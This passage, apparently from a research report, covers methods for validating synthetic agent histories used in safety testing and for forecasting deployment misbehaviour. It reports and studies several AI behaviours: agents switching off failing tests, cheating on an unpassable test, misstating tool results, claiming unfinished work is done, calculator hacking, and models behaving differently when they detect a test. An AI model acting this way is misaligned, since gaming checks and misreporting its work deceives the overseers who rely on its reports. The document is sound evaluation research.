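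If a program can recognise a pattern, such as a forced overwrite of a shared code branch, the tester can search for it in a much larger log than the reference sample. AgentLogs, for example, has more than 600,000 sessions. Searching that many sessions is harder when a person or model has to judge the pattern, and the report can then give only the upper limit.

### Testing the check with planted defects

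Power formulas assume a simple kind of difference. Planting known faults tests any check more directly and can expose a weak discriminator.

Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026) do this in *SynAE*, a framework for judging synthetic test data for agents that use tools over several turns. Its measures cover instructions and responses, tool calls, final outputs, and how other agents perform on the tasks. They assess whether each example is valid, how closely the synthetic set resembles the real one, and how varied the synthetic set is.

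The researchers damaged copies of three existing datasets in several ways. They repeated one conversation many times, masked words and had a model fill the gaps, or gave tools the wrong inputs. They also had a model write new conversations from a few examples. These are some results for T1, a set of 225 conversations about tourist attractions. "Precision" is the share of synthetic outputs that lie close to a real one, and "coverage" is the share of real outputs that lie close to a synthetic one:

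| Planted defect | What caught it | What missed it |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation fills the whole set | Coverage fell from 92% to 0.4%, and the Vendi score for instructions from 9.0 to 1.0 | Precision stayed at 99% |
| A model refills 90% of the words | Precision fell from 100% to 24% | The Vendi score rose from 9.8 to 25.0, and the ranking of agents stayed the same |
| Some tool calls have wrong inputs | The share judged valid fell about as fast as the share of damaged calls rose | Counts of which tools the agent used, since the tool names don't change |
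| The model sees the same five examples every time | Coverage was 52%, compared with 71% for examples chosen at random | Tool usage was about equally close to the original |

A tester would have accepted a set containing a single conversation if they had looked only at precision, and would have preferred the garbled text to the original if they had looked only at variety. The ranking of agents is a coarse measure here because the researchers used only three agents, which can be ordered in just six ways.

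A measure that works on one dataset can fail on another. In ACP, a set of planning questions with mostly yes-or-no answers, precision and coverage of the outputs stayed at 100% even when the model had refilled 70% of the words in the questions. The measures of the questions themselves had worsened a lot by then. SynAE also relies on a model to judge validity, and that model's judgments on 100 samples agreed with people's only moderately more than chance would predict (0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The "real" data were benchmarks, and the conversations were much shorter than six weeks of work.

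A tester with long histories can use the same approach. The tester could keep half of the real users' histories as the reference and damage some of the other half by replacing every stale note with a current one, moving all corrections to the start, or swapping memory files between histories. Running the check many times with 5%, 10% and 20% of those histories damaged shows how often it detects each amount, and running it with none damaged shows its false-alarm rate.

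A check that finds every planted defect could still miss defects in the synthetic set that nobody thought to plant.

### Tuning the generator until it passes

A tester whose synthetic set fails will naturally fix it and test it again. Wang, Maddi and colleagues demonstrate this use of SynAE. Their initial data had few examples of some types of attraction and scored 0.48 for diversity. Replacing words such as "art" with "sporting" raised diversity to 0.65 but lowered validity from 1.0 to 0.82, because the replies no longer fitted the requests. Generating new conversations with GPT-4o-mini brought diversity to 0.70 and validity to 0.99.

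This is a sensible way to find faults, but the final scores come from the same measures that guided the changes. They show that the tuning worked but give little evidence of realism in other respects. An unrealistic set can also pass by chance over repeated attempts, even without tuning. If each attempt has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts passes is 88%.

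Active optimisation is worse because the generator can learn the weaknesses of the check. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated user to make a discriminator classify its messages as human. With a fixed discriminator, the simulator reached the maximum score within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the judge and found that their simulator could learn to seem more human than real people, so they capped the reward to discourage this.

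A tester can use three remedies, preferably together.

**Held-out features** are ones that nobody uses to write or revise the histories. For example, a tester who tunes the number of turns and corrections could hold out the time between sessions or the share of notes that the history supports. A held-out feature is weaker evidence if it closely tracks a tuned one, as the number of tool calls tracks the number of turns. It stops being held out once the tester revises the histories in response to results on it.

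**Fresh real data** guards against fitting the quirks of one sample. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes how analysts overfit even data reserved for testing when they use it repeatedly, and cites machine-learning competitions where scores were better on a reused test set than on one used once. Its follow-up, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), offers an algorithm that makes repeated use safer, but collecting new data is simpler when that is possible. Fresh data from the same source has the same gaps, though. New SWE-chat sessions would still lack much of the abandoned work, and the checks would still miss any feature that nobody measures.

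**An independent discriminator** can find faults outside the chosen features. Gul, Laban and colleagues retrained their discriminator every 25 steps and evaluated the final simulator with other discriminators, including Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. A conversation passed if any one of three discriminators classified it as real, so adding discriminators makes passing easier. By this rule, the final simulator passed in 71.8% of conversations, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol. They also showed their own discriminators only the user's messages, because the assistant's replies always revealed which conversations were simulated.

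Wang, Zhang and colleagues evaluated their simulator with a different judge model, new users and 360 human participants. The new judge clearly preferred their simulator to the alternatives, but the human results were less clear. On Reddit discussions, people picked its replies as the real ones 50% of the time, compared with 52% for a simulator trained only to match what users had said. A second discriminator is most useful when it differs from the first in what it reads and how it was trained.

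### A procedure for 500 against 500

Suppose the tester's 500 real histories come from 250 users with two each, and the within-user correlation is 0.3. A workable procedure is:

1. Before generating anything, choose a few main features and their margins, and reserve two or three other features.
2. Split the real histories by user into a development half and a locked half of 250 each.
3. Plant defects in the development half, and repair or drop any check that misses the ones that matter.
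4. Write the synthetic histories and tune them against the development half only.
5. Freeze the synthetic set and open the locked half once. Compute an interval for each main and reserved feature by resampling whole users, and compare measures without a natural scale with their noise floor.
6. Train a new discriminator on the development half and half of the synthetic histories, then test it on the rest of both sets.
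7. If the set fails, report the failure. A revised set needs new real histories for its final check.

Setting aside the locked half reduces precision. For a feature that occurs in 30% of histories, the smallest margin that gives an 80% chance of passing is about 11 points. Writing unlimited synthetic histories would reduce it only to about 10, because the number of real histories sets the limit. In the example of the agent that switches off tests, where the true rate is 3.7%, an 11-point error would move the estimated rate by about one percentage point. Five hundred real histories are enough to rule out large mismatches in common features, but a precise estimate needs several times as many.

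The report should state where and when the real histories were collected, how many users they come from and the effective sample size. For each feature, it should give the margin, the reason for it, the interval, and whether anyone used the feature for tuning. It should also include the number of versions the tester tried, every failed check, the planted defects that went undetected, and upper limits for rare patterns. One line might read: "Many corrections: 30% real, 28% synthetic; 90% interval for the gap −4 to 8 points; margin 12 points, fixed in advance; not used in tuning." A reader who thinks 12 points is too generous can see from the interval that the data would also support a margin of 9 points, but not 5.

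## What share of the variation that matters can features capture?

A synthetic set that passes the procedure above matches real usage on the features the tester chose, within the stated margins. The match is more useful the more closely those features are related to the behaviour under test. For example, matching how often users correct an agent is enough if its tendency to switch off failing tests depends only on those corrections, but if that tendency depends on something nobody measured, the set can pass every check and still give the wrong rate.

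### Splitting the variance

As in the opening section, let *b*(*h*) be the probability that the model shows the behaviour after history *h*. Differences between histories matter to the test only if they change this probability, so the variation that matters is Var(*b*), the variance of *b*(*h*) across real histories.

Let *f* stand for the values of all the chosen features. The law of total variance splits Var(*b*) into two parts:

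Var(*b*) = Var(E[*b* | *f*]) + E[Var(*b* | *f*)]

E[*b* | *f*] is the average probability among histories with the same feature values. The first part is the variation between groups of histories that the features tell apart, and the second is the variation that remains inside those groups. The explained share is the first part divided by the total:

explained share = Var(E[*b* | *f*]) / Var(*b*)

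Suppose the model misbehaves with probability 0.5 after 2% of real histories and never after the others (invented figures). The average is 0.01, and

Var(*b*) = 0.02 × 0.5² − 0.01² = 0.0049

Suppose also that 20% of histories contain a half-finished database migration, including all the risky ones. One in ten of these histories is then risky, so their average probability is 0.05, and the average for the rest is zero. This gives

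Var(E[*b* | *f*]) = 0.2 × 0.05² − 0.01² = 0.0004

Every risky history contains a half-finished migration, but that feature explains only about 8% of the variance (0.0004/0.0049). A tester could put a half-finished migration in exactly 100 of 500 synthetic histories and pass the check without including any risky histories. The measured rate would then be zero, when the real rate is 1%.

The explained share rises as the feature picks out the risky histories more narrowly:

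| Histories with the feature | Risky histories among them | Explained share |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8% |
| 10% | 20% | 18% |
| 4% | 50% | 49% |
| 2% | 100% | 100% |

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the equivalent of *b* for single queries and found that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. They used the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest probability in a much larger deployment. With 900 test queries and 90,000 deployment queries, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so it can't make up for risky histories that a synthetic set lacks.

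The share of variation that features explain applies only to one behaviour, one model and one population of users. For example, the number of corrections might explain most of the variation in how often a model switches off tests, but almost none of the variation in how often it leaks passwords.

### A mismatch proves more than a match

Any statement about features, such as "the user made more than ten corrections", picks out a collection of histories. If the statement is true of 30% of real histories and 5% of synthetic ones, the two distributions give that collection different shares, so they are at least 0.25 apart in total variation distance. In general,

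distance between feature distributions ≤ distance between whole histories

Computing features from histories can hide a difference between two distributions but can't create one. This follows from the data-processing inequality, which holds for measures such as the Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergences. Once the tester has ruled out chance, a mismatch on any feature proves that the distributions of whole histories differ. They can still differ in other ways even if every computed feature matches perfectly.

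The inequality also covers features that a model labels, provided the same model labels both sets with the same instructions. In the earlier example, the judge's labels gave different correction rates although the true rates were equal. The sets did differ, because the synthetic corrections were easier to recognise, so the tester would be wrong only about which feature differed.

The result of a check therefore depends on which features it measures. Mehri and colleagues found that simulated users came fairly close to real ones in how they made requests and gave background, but differed much more in their style and in the function of each message. A check limited to requests and background would have made the same simulators look considerably more realistic.

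Even an exact match on features limits the error in the estimated rate only loosely. Let *w*(*f*) be the share of histories with feature values *f*, now the same in both sets, and let *D*(*f*) be the total variation distance between the real and synthetic histories that have those values. As with whole sets, the error within each group is at most *D*(*f*), so

|error in the estimated rate| ≤ Σ *w*(*f*) *D*(*f*)

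In the migration example, one group makes up 20% of the histories, and the synthetic set lacks the risky tenth of that group. If the sets are otherwise identical, the bound is 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 percentage points. The actual error is 1 point, because the risky histories have a probability of 0.5 rather than 1.

The explained share doesn't appear in this bound because it describes only real histories. Suppose corrections explain 100% of the variation in real use, as in the opening section's invented example of the agent that switches off failing tests. A synthetic set can have the right number of corrections and still give the wrong estimate. If every synthetic history also contains an implausible file name that shows the model it is being tested, and the model then never misbehaves, the estimate is 0% instead of 3.7%.

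A high explained share does help if the synthetic set contains only kinds of histories that occur in real use, in the wrong proportions. Let *r*(*h*) be how over-represented a history is within its group, so that 1 means the right proportion and 0 means that it is missing. Then

|error| ≤ √(E[Var(*b* | *f*)]) × √(E[(*r* − 1)²])

where both averages are over real histories. The first factor is the square root of the unexplained variance, so the error shrinks as the features explain more. In the migration example, the factors are about 0.067 and 0.149, and their product is exactly the 1-point error. Histories assembled from real logs may come close to meeting this condition. Histories that a model invents from scratch probably don't, and a kind of history that never occurs in real use makes the second factor infinite.

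### Matching each feature but not the combinations

Suppose half of all real histories are long and half contain many errors. If the long histories are exactly the ones with many errors, 50% of histories have both features. If the two features are independent, only 25% do:

| | Long, many errors | Long, few errors | Short, many errors | Short, few errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real: perfectly linked | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
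| Synthetic: independent | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Checking each feature separately finds no difference, but the two joint distributions are 0.5 apart, with 50% of real histories and 25% of synthetic ones both long and full of errors. If the agent deletes a needed file after 10% of such histories, and never otherwise, it does so after 5% of all real histories and 2.5% of all synthetic ones.

A generator that draws the length from one list and the number of errors from another will produce this fault. Comparing pairs of features finds it, but can miss a mismatch among three. Suppose three features each occur in half of the histories, and every pair occurs together in a quarter. If all three are independent, they occur together in 12.5% of histories. But if the third feature is present only when the first two are both present or both absent, and always then, all three occur together in 25%,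 even though every pair still looks independent.

Checking every combination of features soon becomes impossible. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, more than the number of histories in either set. The tester can instead train a discriminator on the table of feature values alone and see whether it can separate the two sets. An even easier approach is to preserve the combinations during generation by copying all the feature values in each synthetic history's plan from one real history, rather than drawing each value separately. The tester still has to check that the finished histories follow their plans.

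### Order, causes and hidden state

Synthetic and real sessions can match on every combination of event counts and still differ in the order of events. For example, two sessions might each contain one edit, one correction, one failed test run and one successful run. In the first, the edit breaks the test, the user corrects it, and the test passes, so the session ends with a working program. In the second, the test passes, the user corrects a detail, and the agent's edit then breaks the test just before the session ends, leaving the program broken. Measures of clustering and of the time since the last correction capture some of these differences, but a tester has to think of each measure.

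The same question can get a different answer depending on the conversation before it. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) looked at questions that appeared more than once across 100 conversations with a Llama 3.1 model. For some of these questions, the model showed the studied behaviour in one conversation but not in another. These inconsistencies were generally more common in conversations that stayed on one topic, which suggests that a coherent history affects later answers more. A synthetic history made of unrelated fragments could therefore affect a model less than a real history with the same counts.

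Real events also cause one another. In the developer's online shop, a rounding mistake at turn 40 might produce a wrong order total at turn 90, a complaint at turn 91 and a warning in the memory file that evening. A generator could include mistakes, complaints and warnings at realistic rates without connecting them. The user would then complain about a total that no code miscalculated, and a model looking for the cause would find none. A tester can turn some of these links into features, such as the share of complaints that refer to an identifiable earlier action, or the share of test failures that an earlier edit caused.

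Some of what affects the model isn't in the transcript. Williams and colleagues traced their largest forecast errors mainly to differences in the environment, such as the state of tools, rather than to the mix of conversations. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed real chats from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. Most of the original replies came from GPT-4o, and 86.2% of the scored replies in the original logs showed behaviour linked to delusions. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, only 50.3% did. Some drop was inevitable because the researchers had picked these conversations for their bad replies. But they also point out that the replays lacked whatever system prompts and memories the original chatbot had. If such hidden state affects behaviour, features of the text can't explain all the variation.

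### Why one run per history is not enough

To estimate the explained share, a tester has to know how *b* varies among histories with the same features. One run on each history can't reveal this. Consider two possible worlds for the agent that switches off tests. In both, 30% of histories have many corrections, and the probability after each of the other histories is 1%:

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
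| After many corrections | Every history has *b* = 10% | A fifth have *b* = 50%, the rest 0% |
| Share of single runs with the behaviour, after many corrections | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that two runs from the same history both show it, after many corrections | 1% | 5% |
| Explained share of the corrections feature | 100% | 12% |

With one run per history, the two worlds produce the same data. In both, corrections explain about 5% of the variance of the yes-or-no outcomes, because most of that variance is chance in the individual run. An ordinary regression would therefore make a feature that explains everything look almost useless. Repeated runs separate the two worlds:

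1. Run the model *K* times from the end of each real history, with the same next request, and record the share *m* of runs that show the behaviour.
2. Compute *m*(1 − *m*)/(*K* − 1) for each history. This estimates how much chance contributes to the variance of *m*. Subtract the average from the variance of *m* across histories, and the remainder estimates Var(*b*).
3. Train a predictor on the features of some users' histories, predict *m* for other users, and compute the average squared error. Subtract the same contribution from chance and divide by Var(*b*). The result is the unexplained share, and 1 minus it is the explained share.
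4. Do the same with a predictor that reads the whole history, the memory file and the repository.

If the features explain 30% and the full reader 80%, at least half of the relevant variation comes from things in the record that the features leave out. If both explain only 30%, either the features contain everything the reader can use or the reader is poor. A weak predictor makes the share look too low, so each figure is a lower estimate of what the same information could explain.

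*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies this split of variance to ordinary benchmarks, with questions in place of histories. Extra runs stop helping once the average run-to-run variance, divided by *K*, is much smaller than the variance between questions. In Miller's example, where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1, two runs per question reduce the variance of the overall score by a third and six runs by five-ninths, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Rare behaviours need more runs. In world A, the run-to-run variance is 20 times the variance between histories, so even with 20 runs per history, half of the observed variance would still be noise. For 500 histories, those 10,000 runs would cost about $18,000 at the benchmark price in the opening section, and long histories would cost more.

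Miller advises against setting the model's sampling temperature to zero to avoid this expense. At zero, the model always picks its most likely output, which changes the quantity being measured. A model that gives the right answer 60% of the time at the normal setting may give it every time at zero. In a true-or-false example, setting the temperature to zero triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

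The proportion of noise varies widely. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their agents 64 times on each question from two benchmarks. They report the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance between questions rather than between runs. It ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, a set of tasks that require tools and reasoning. The lowest value was for GPT-4o on the hardest tasks, where about 70% of the variance came from differences between runs. The estimates stabilized after 8 to 16 runs on structured tasks but needed at least 32 on complex ones.

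Two details of the calculation matter for histories. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) removes the remaining noise from each average before computing the variance between groups, as in step 2. It also subtracts each task's mean before combining tasks, so that differences in difficulty don't look like differences between agents. Histories raise a similar problem, since some end with a riskier request than others. To measure what the past contributes, the tester has to put the same request after many different histories. *Semantic Variability of Replies Across LLMs* (2026) used a simple version of this design, with 100 replies to each message without the chat history and 100 with it. The median similarity between the two sets was only about 0.40 to 0.45 for the four models, so the history changed much of what they wrote.

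The procedure requires real histories that the tester can run, but the 500 in the running example can only be read. The tester may be able to restore some of the repositories, or study a behaviour that appears in the next reply before any tool call. Neither option covers all histories equally well. Rare risks are also hard to study this way. If 2% of histories are risky, 500 contain about ten, so the estimate of the explained share is very uncertain.

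### Swapping real parts into synthetic histories

A tester can also check which parts of a synthetic history matter by replacing them, one at a time, with real data. For example, the tester can replace the invented tool results with real ones, run the model several times, and see whether the rate of the behaviour moves towards the rate on real histories. The same can be done with the user's messages, the memory file and the repository. Each swap shows the effect of everything in that part, including details for which nobody has defined a feature.

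Kissane and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Petri audits in which a coding task included a test that the model could not pass honestly. When they gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases instead of invented ones, the audits' win rate against real sessions rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. But the model under test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not cheat significantly more or less often. The invented material, though easy to recognise, apparently had little effect on cheating. However, the experiment had only 50 audits per condition, and a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that nobody is testing it.

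The effect of a swap can depend on the rest of the history. In a scenario where the model learns that it will be shut down, real materials alone left the audits' win rate near 0%. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real materials then brought it to 19.3%. Testers should therefore try combinations of swaps and also put synthetic parts into real histories. The parts have to fit together, because a real test log from another repository, for example, would create a new inconsistency.

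### No published share for long-run states

A search found no studies that report what share of the variation features explain over weeks of use. The closest results concern short conversations, internal measurements or other kinds of outcomes.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) studied a direction in the internal activity of three open-weight models. One end corresponds to the usual helpful assistant and the other to characters unlike it, such as a hermit or a ghost. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, an embedding of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the next reply's position along this direction, but only 10% of the variance in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. The 53% to 77% range is high for a single message, but part of it may come from telling subjects apart, since the conversations ranged from coding help to therapy and philosophy.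 Each message also depends on the conversation that led to it.

A second experiment in the same work comes closer to measuring how much of the variation in a harmful behaviour a feature explains. The researchers created 2,750 opening turns by giving the model various roles and questions, followed each with 440 harmful requests, and recorded how often the model complied. The model's position after the first turn had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with that rate. Squaring the correlation shows that a straight-line prediction from position explains about 15% to 27% of the variation. Much of the rest depended on the role itself. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the usual assistant, so a feature that measured only distance would treat them as the same, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

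The share can depend heavily on the model. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026), features of how a discussion among AI agents developed explained 46.4% of the variance in creativity for o3 with high reasoning effort, 27.9% for GPT-4.1, and 19.1% for groups of mixed models. These figures can't replace a safety test, because creativity here is a property of the discussion itself, not of what a model does afterwards.

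*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) used features much like those in this report, including the number of turns, the length of each side's text and an embedding of the history. These features predicted only weakly whether a judge would prefer a reply written with the full conversation or one written without the assistant's earlier messages, with an F1 score of 0.61 (1 is perfect). Nearly all of the 20 most influential features came from the embeddings rather than the simple counts. Because the judge's preference is partly random, the score doesn't show how much a better set of features could have improved the prediction.

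Moore and colleagues measured harmful behaviour using real histories. For GPT-5.4, adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which it failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. They also fitted a regression with two features, the number of added messages and how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. A hundred more messages raised the rate of delusion-linked behaviour by about 4 percentage points. We can't tell from this average effect what share of the variation the features explain, because that share also depends on how much else varies between histories, and the study ran each model only once per message.

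### Realistic messages in unrealistic conversations

*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes an experiment that fixed one feature almost completely. The researchers showed a language model many real WildChat messages paired with short descriptions, then had it write new user messages from descriptions of the same kind. They let Petri's auditor use this generator in 50 audits for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users too readily. A judge compared the results with real WildChat conversations in which the user was in an unusual or vulnerable situation.

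When the judge saw only the first message, it mistook the synthetic one for the real one in 47% of pairs, which is close to chance and up from 23% without the generator. When it saw whole conversations, the generator did not improve this rate, which is consistent with the data-processing inequality.

The judge's written reasoning suggests which clues remained. It cited unrealistic user behaviour in 21% of cases before and 7% after, but it still mentioned the harmful subject and how neatly the story escalated. When the judge mistook a real conversation for the audit, it often mentioned a harmful subject there too, but rarely a neat story. The story's shape therefore seems to be the better clue. Checks of single messages cannot detect it, because it depends on the order and causes of events. However, a judge's stated reasons may not be its actual ones. The experiment also measured only how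 recognisable the audits were, not whether the models behaved differently. A judge needs only one strong clue, so removing another may not change its accuracy, even if the removed clue affected the model under test.

A comparison of whole sets can also miss synthetic messages that are individually plausible but appear in the wrong conversations. Suppose half of real users reply tersely, mainly after a bad answer. A simulator that is terse half the time at random has the right distribution of message lengths, but its terseness doesn't depend on the answer. Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Real or Robotic?*, used a paired design that detects this. They took the first message and the chatbot's reply from WildChat conversations, had a model write the user's next message, and compared it with what that user had actually written. For this comparison, they used 21 measures of wording, grammar,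 meaning and style, and computed how strongly the real and simulated values correlated across conversations.

The correlations were low for all nine open-weight models tested, and the instructions made more difference than the choice of model. But 12 people who attempted the same task did better than the models only on grammar, not on wording, meaning or style. Much of what a person writes next is hard to predict from two messages, so a low correlation alone doesn't show that a simulator is unrealistic. The models also rarely ended a conversation, which is better evidence that they are unrealistic. They continued between 87.1% and 98.6% of the time and predicted endings worse than random guessing would, while the human volunteers did better than random. Sessions written by such a simulator would tend to continue until they reached some limit.

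In a larger comparison of 100,000 conversations, simulation worked better when the real user wrote like a language model, with longer, polite messages and few typos. It also worked better for stories than for technical subjects such as programming. In the version published in 2026, Ivey and colleagues conclude that the models simulate only a narrow range of human dialogue. The models date from 2024 and wrote only one message each, so newer simulators may do better. The pattern is still a concern for a tester with coding histories, because an average over all users can hide a poor match for the curt, hurried users who correct an agent most.

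### Why compare features at all

Features are cheap to compute. A program can count turns, tool errors and old notes in 500 histories within minutes, while repeated runs and trained discriminators cost money and require real histories that the tester may not be able to run. Features also help the tester find what to repair. If a discriminator recognises 95% of the synthetic histories, the tester knows only that something is wrong. But if 5% of the synthetic histories contain many corrections, compared with 30% of the real ones, the tester knows to generate more histories with many corrections.

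For some behaviours, a few features may be enough. Whether an agent forgets a spoken instruction may depend mainly on whether compaction happened after the instruction and whether the memory file repeats it. A tester who understands the mechanism can choose such features directly, then run a few histories repeatedly to see whether results still vary much between histories with the same feature values.

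A feature that explains little of the variance can still help testers find risky histories. The half-finished migration explained only 8% of the variance, but every risky history contained one. If a tester took 500 real histories with that feature instead of 500 at random, about 50 would be risky instead of 10. The tester could then look for what else distinguishes the risky ones. To estimate the overall rate, the tester would weight the results back to the feature's real share of 20%.

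## Do matched histories predict behaviour in deployment?

The checks described so far compare histories with each other. Finding out whether a model then behaves as it would in real use requires measuring its behaviour both in the test and in deployment. The studies in this section don't use synthetic histories of several weeks. Some replay real conversations with a new final reply, and others replace people with simulated customers for one short task. They still show how far realistic text leads to accurate predictions of behaviour.

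### Forecasts from real conversations

Williams and colleagues started from text that needed no realism check, because it came from real ChatGPT conversations. Their method, deployment simulation, has four steps:

1. Have the candidate model write a new final reply to each conversation in a sample of recent traffic, in an environment that resembles the real product.
2. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
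3. Have a grading model with fixed instructions label each new reply for every tracked misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
4. After release, label real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

The team tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern harmful content or conversations, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that isn't done. The team revised its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before any member had looked at the production results. It made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

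Across the three models and 20 categories, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 replies would be 15 or 6.7.

These figures are less impressive than they look, since a forecast that simply repeats GPT-5.2's rates does about as well. That forecast works because GPT-5.4's rates ranged widely, from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, and most of the misbehaviours that were common in GPT-5.2 stayed common. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, its correlation with the actual rates is about 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the simulation, and both have a median error of about a factor of 1.5. In the team's own planned test, the simulation was closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average.

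The simulation was more useful where behaviour changed. It beat the old rates in eight of the 11 categories whose rate had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5. These four show how well and how badly it could do:

| Per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
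| States facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as though it had run a search. This behaviour was forecast to almost disappear, but its rate more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast, so the old rate would have been a better prediction.

Williams and colleagues also tried forecasting from difficult prompts that had provoked misbehaviour in the past, which exist for nine of the harmful-content categories. Across three releases, 13 rates in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them and the difficult prompts for seven, about what chance would give. This is the best evidence in the study that a representative mix of histories matters, because the difficult prompts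 were also real but had been chosen for causing trouble.

### Why real text was not enough

A forecast can be wrong because the conversations have changed since the sample or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. To separate the two, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in conversations from its own deployment. Let *F* be the forecast based on GPT-5.2's conversations, *S* the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations, and *A* the actual rate. Then

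*F*/*A* = (*F*/*S*) × (*S*/*A*)

The model and environment are the same in *F* and *S*, so *F*/*S* measures the effect of the change in conversations. The model and the kind of conversation are the same in *S* and *A*, so *S*/*A* measures the effect of the environment. If the change in conversations halves the estimate and the environment doubles it, the two effects cancel out and the forecast is exactly right by luck.

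The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, that means the environment alone made the behaviour look at least eight times too rare (21/2.5 ≈ 8.4). The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference, since corrected, between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT. Tools that depend on changing outside information, such as web search, are harder to reproduce.

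For synthetic histories, the equation gains a third factor. If *Y* is the rate after synthetic histories, then

*Y*/*A* = (*Y*/*F*) × (*F*/*S*) × (*S*/*A*)

Comparing synthetic histories with a reference sample helps to control *Y*/*F*, and using a recent sample helps to control *F*/*S*, but neither affects *S*/*A*. Even a synthetic set that no discriminator could recognise as synthetic would have had the 21-fold error, because the error came from how the next reply was produced rather than from the text before it.

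A tester can look for this fault by taking the model already in use, running it from the end of each synthetic history, and comparing how often the behaviour occurs with its known rate in deployment. A clear gap means the histories or the environment are at fault, since the model is the same. A match is weaker evidence, because errors can cancel out and a new model may react to things the old one ignored. The check also requires the deployment rate, which outsiders can estimate only for behaviours that show up in public logs.

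OpenAI ran this kind of check on its employees' coding sessions, using the simulated tool results that a discriminator could barely tell from real ones. When GPT-5.4 continued its own sessions with these simulated tools, most rates of misbehaviour matched the real rates to within roughly the margin of error. The method can therefore work for agentic tasks, at least when the tester has the original session and the code as it stood at the time.

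### One reply is not six weeks

Each simulation adds one reply to a conversation that an earlier model shaped. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments. But the results don't show whether a model's behaviour gets worse as its own mistakes, notes and half-finished files accumulate. A new model that writes slightly worse notes than its predecessor would look fine in this test, because it would always start from the predecessor's notes.

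A correct rate per reply is also compatible with very different user experiences. At 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, someone who receives 1,000 replies has about a 30% chance of encountering calculator hacking at least once, if the cases are independent. If the cases came in runs of ten at the same overall rate, only about 3.5% of such users would encounter it, but they would see it repeatedly. To find out which pattern is closer to the truth, a tester has to let the new model continue for many turns and keep what it writes.

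OpenAI says that its experiments also could not be expected to measure behaviours, including failures, that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

### Older conversations as a substitute

Outsiders can't sample OpenAI's traffic, but they can replay conversations from the public WildChat dataset. Williams and colleagues had three models each write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations. Predictions of deployment behaviour based on these replies were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent production data. This is a surprisingly small loss of accuracy, given how old and short the WildChat conversations are.

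Sheahan and Carroll give more detail and include two further models. The correlation between predicted and production rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the true rate. WildChat conversations also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at roughly the rate seen in deployment, although the models that wrote the original replies in 2023 and 2024 predate the behaviour. Old conversations can therefore reveal faults in newer models, as long as they contain the kind of request that triggers those faults.

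The predictions were much worse for the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, which include lying about tools, promising to work in the background and misrepresenting finished work. They report that errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. That figure probably depends on a few extreme ratios, because they also give an average error of only 3.6 times for all eight misalignment categories. The agent-related categories also did significantly worse on a statistical score that allows for small counts, so it is fairly certain that predictions for them were worse, but not by how much. The true rates came from ChatGPT, where agentic work is less common than in a coding product, so predictions of a coding agent's behaviour from chat histories could be even less accurate.

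WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a particular misbehaviour only 63.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Overall rankings were more stable. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, whose audits are entirely synthetic. The two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

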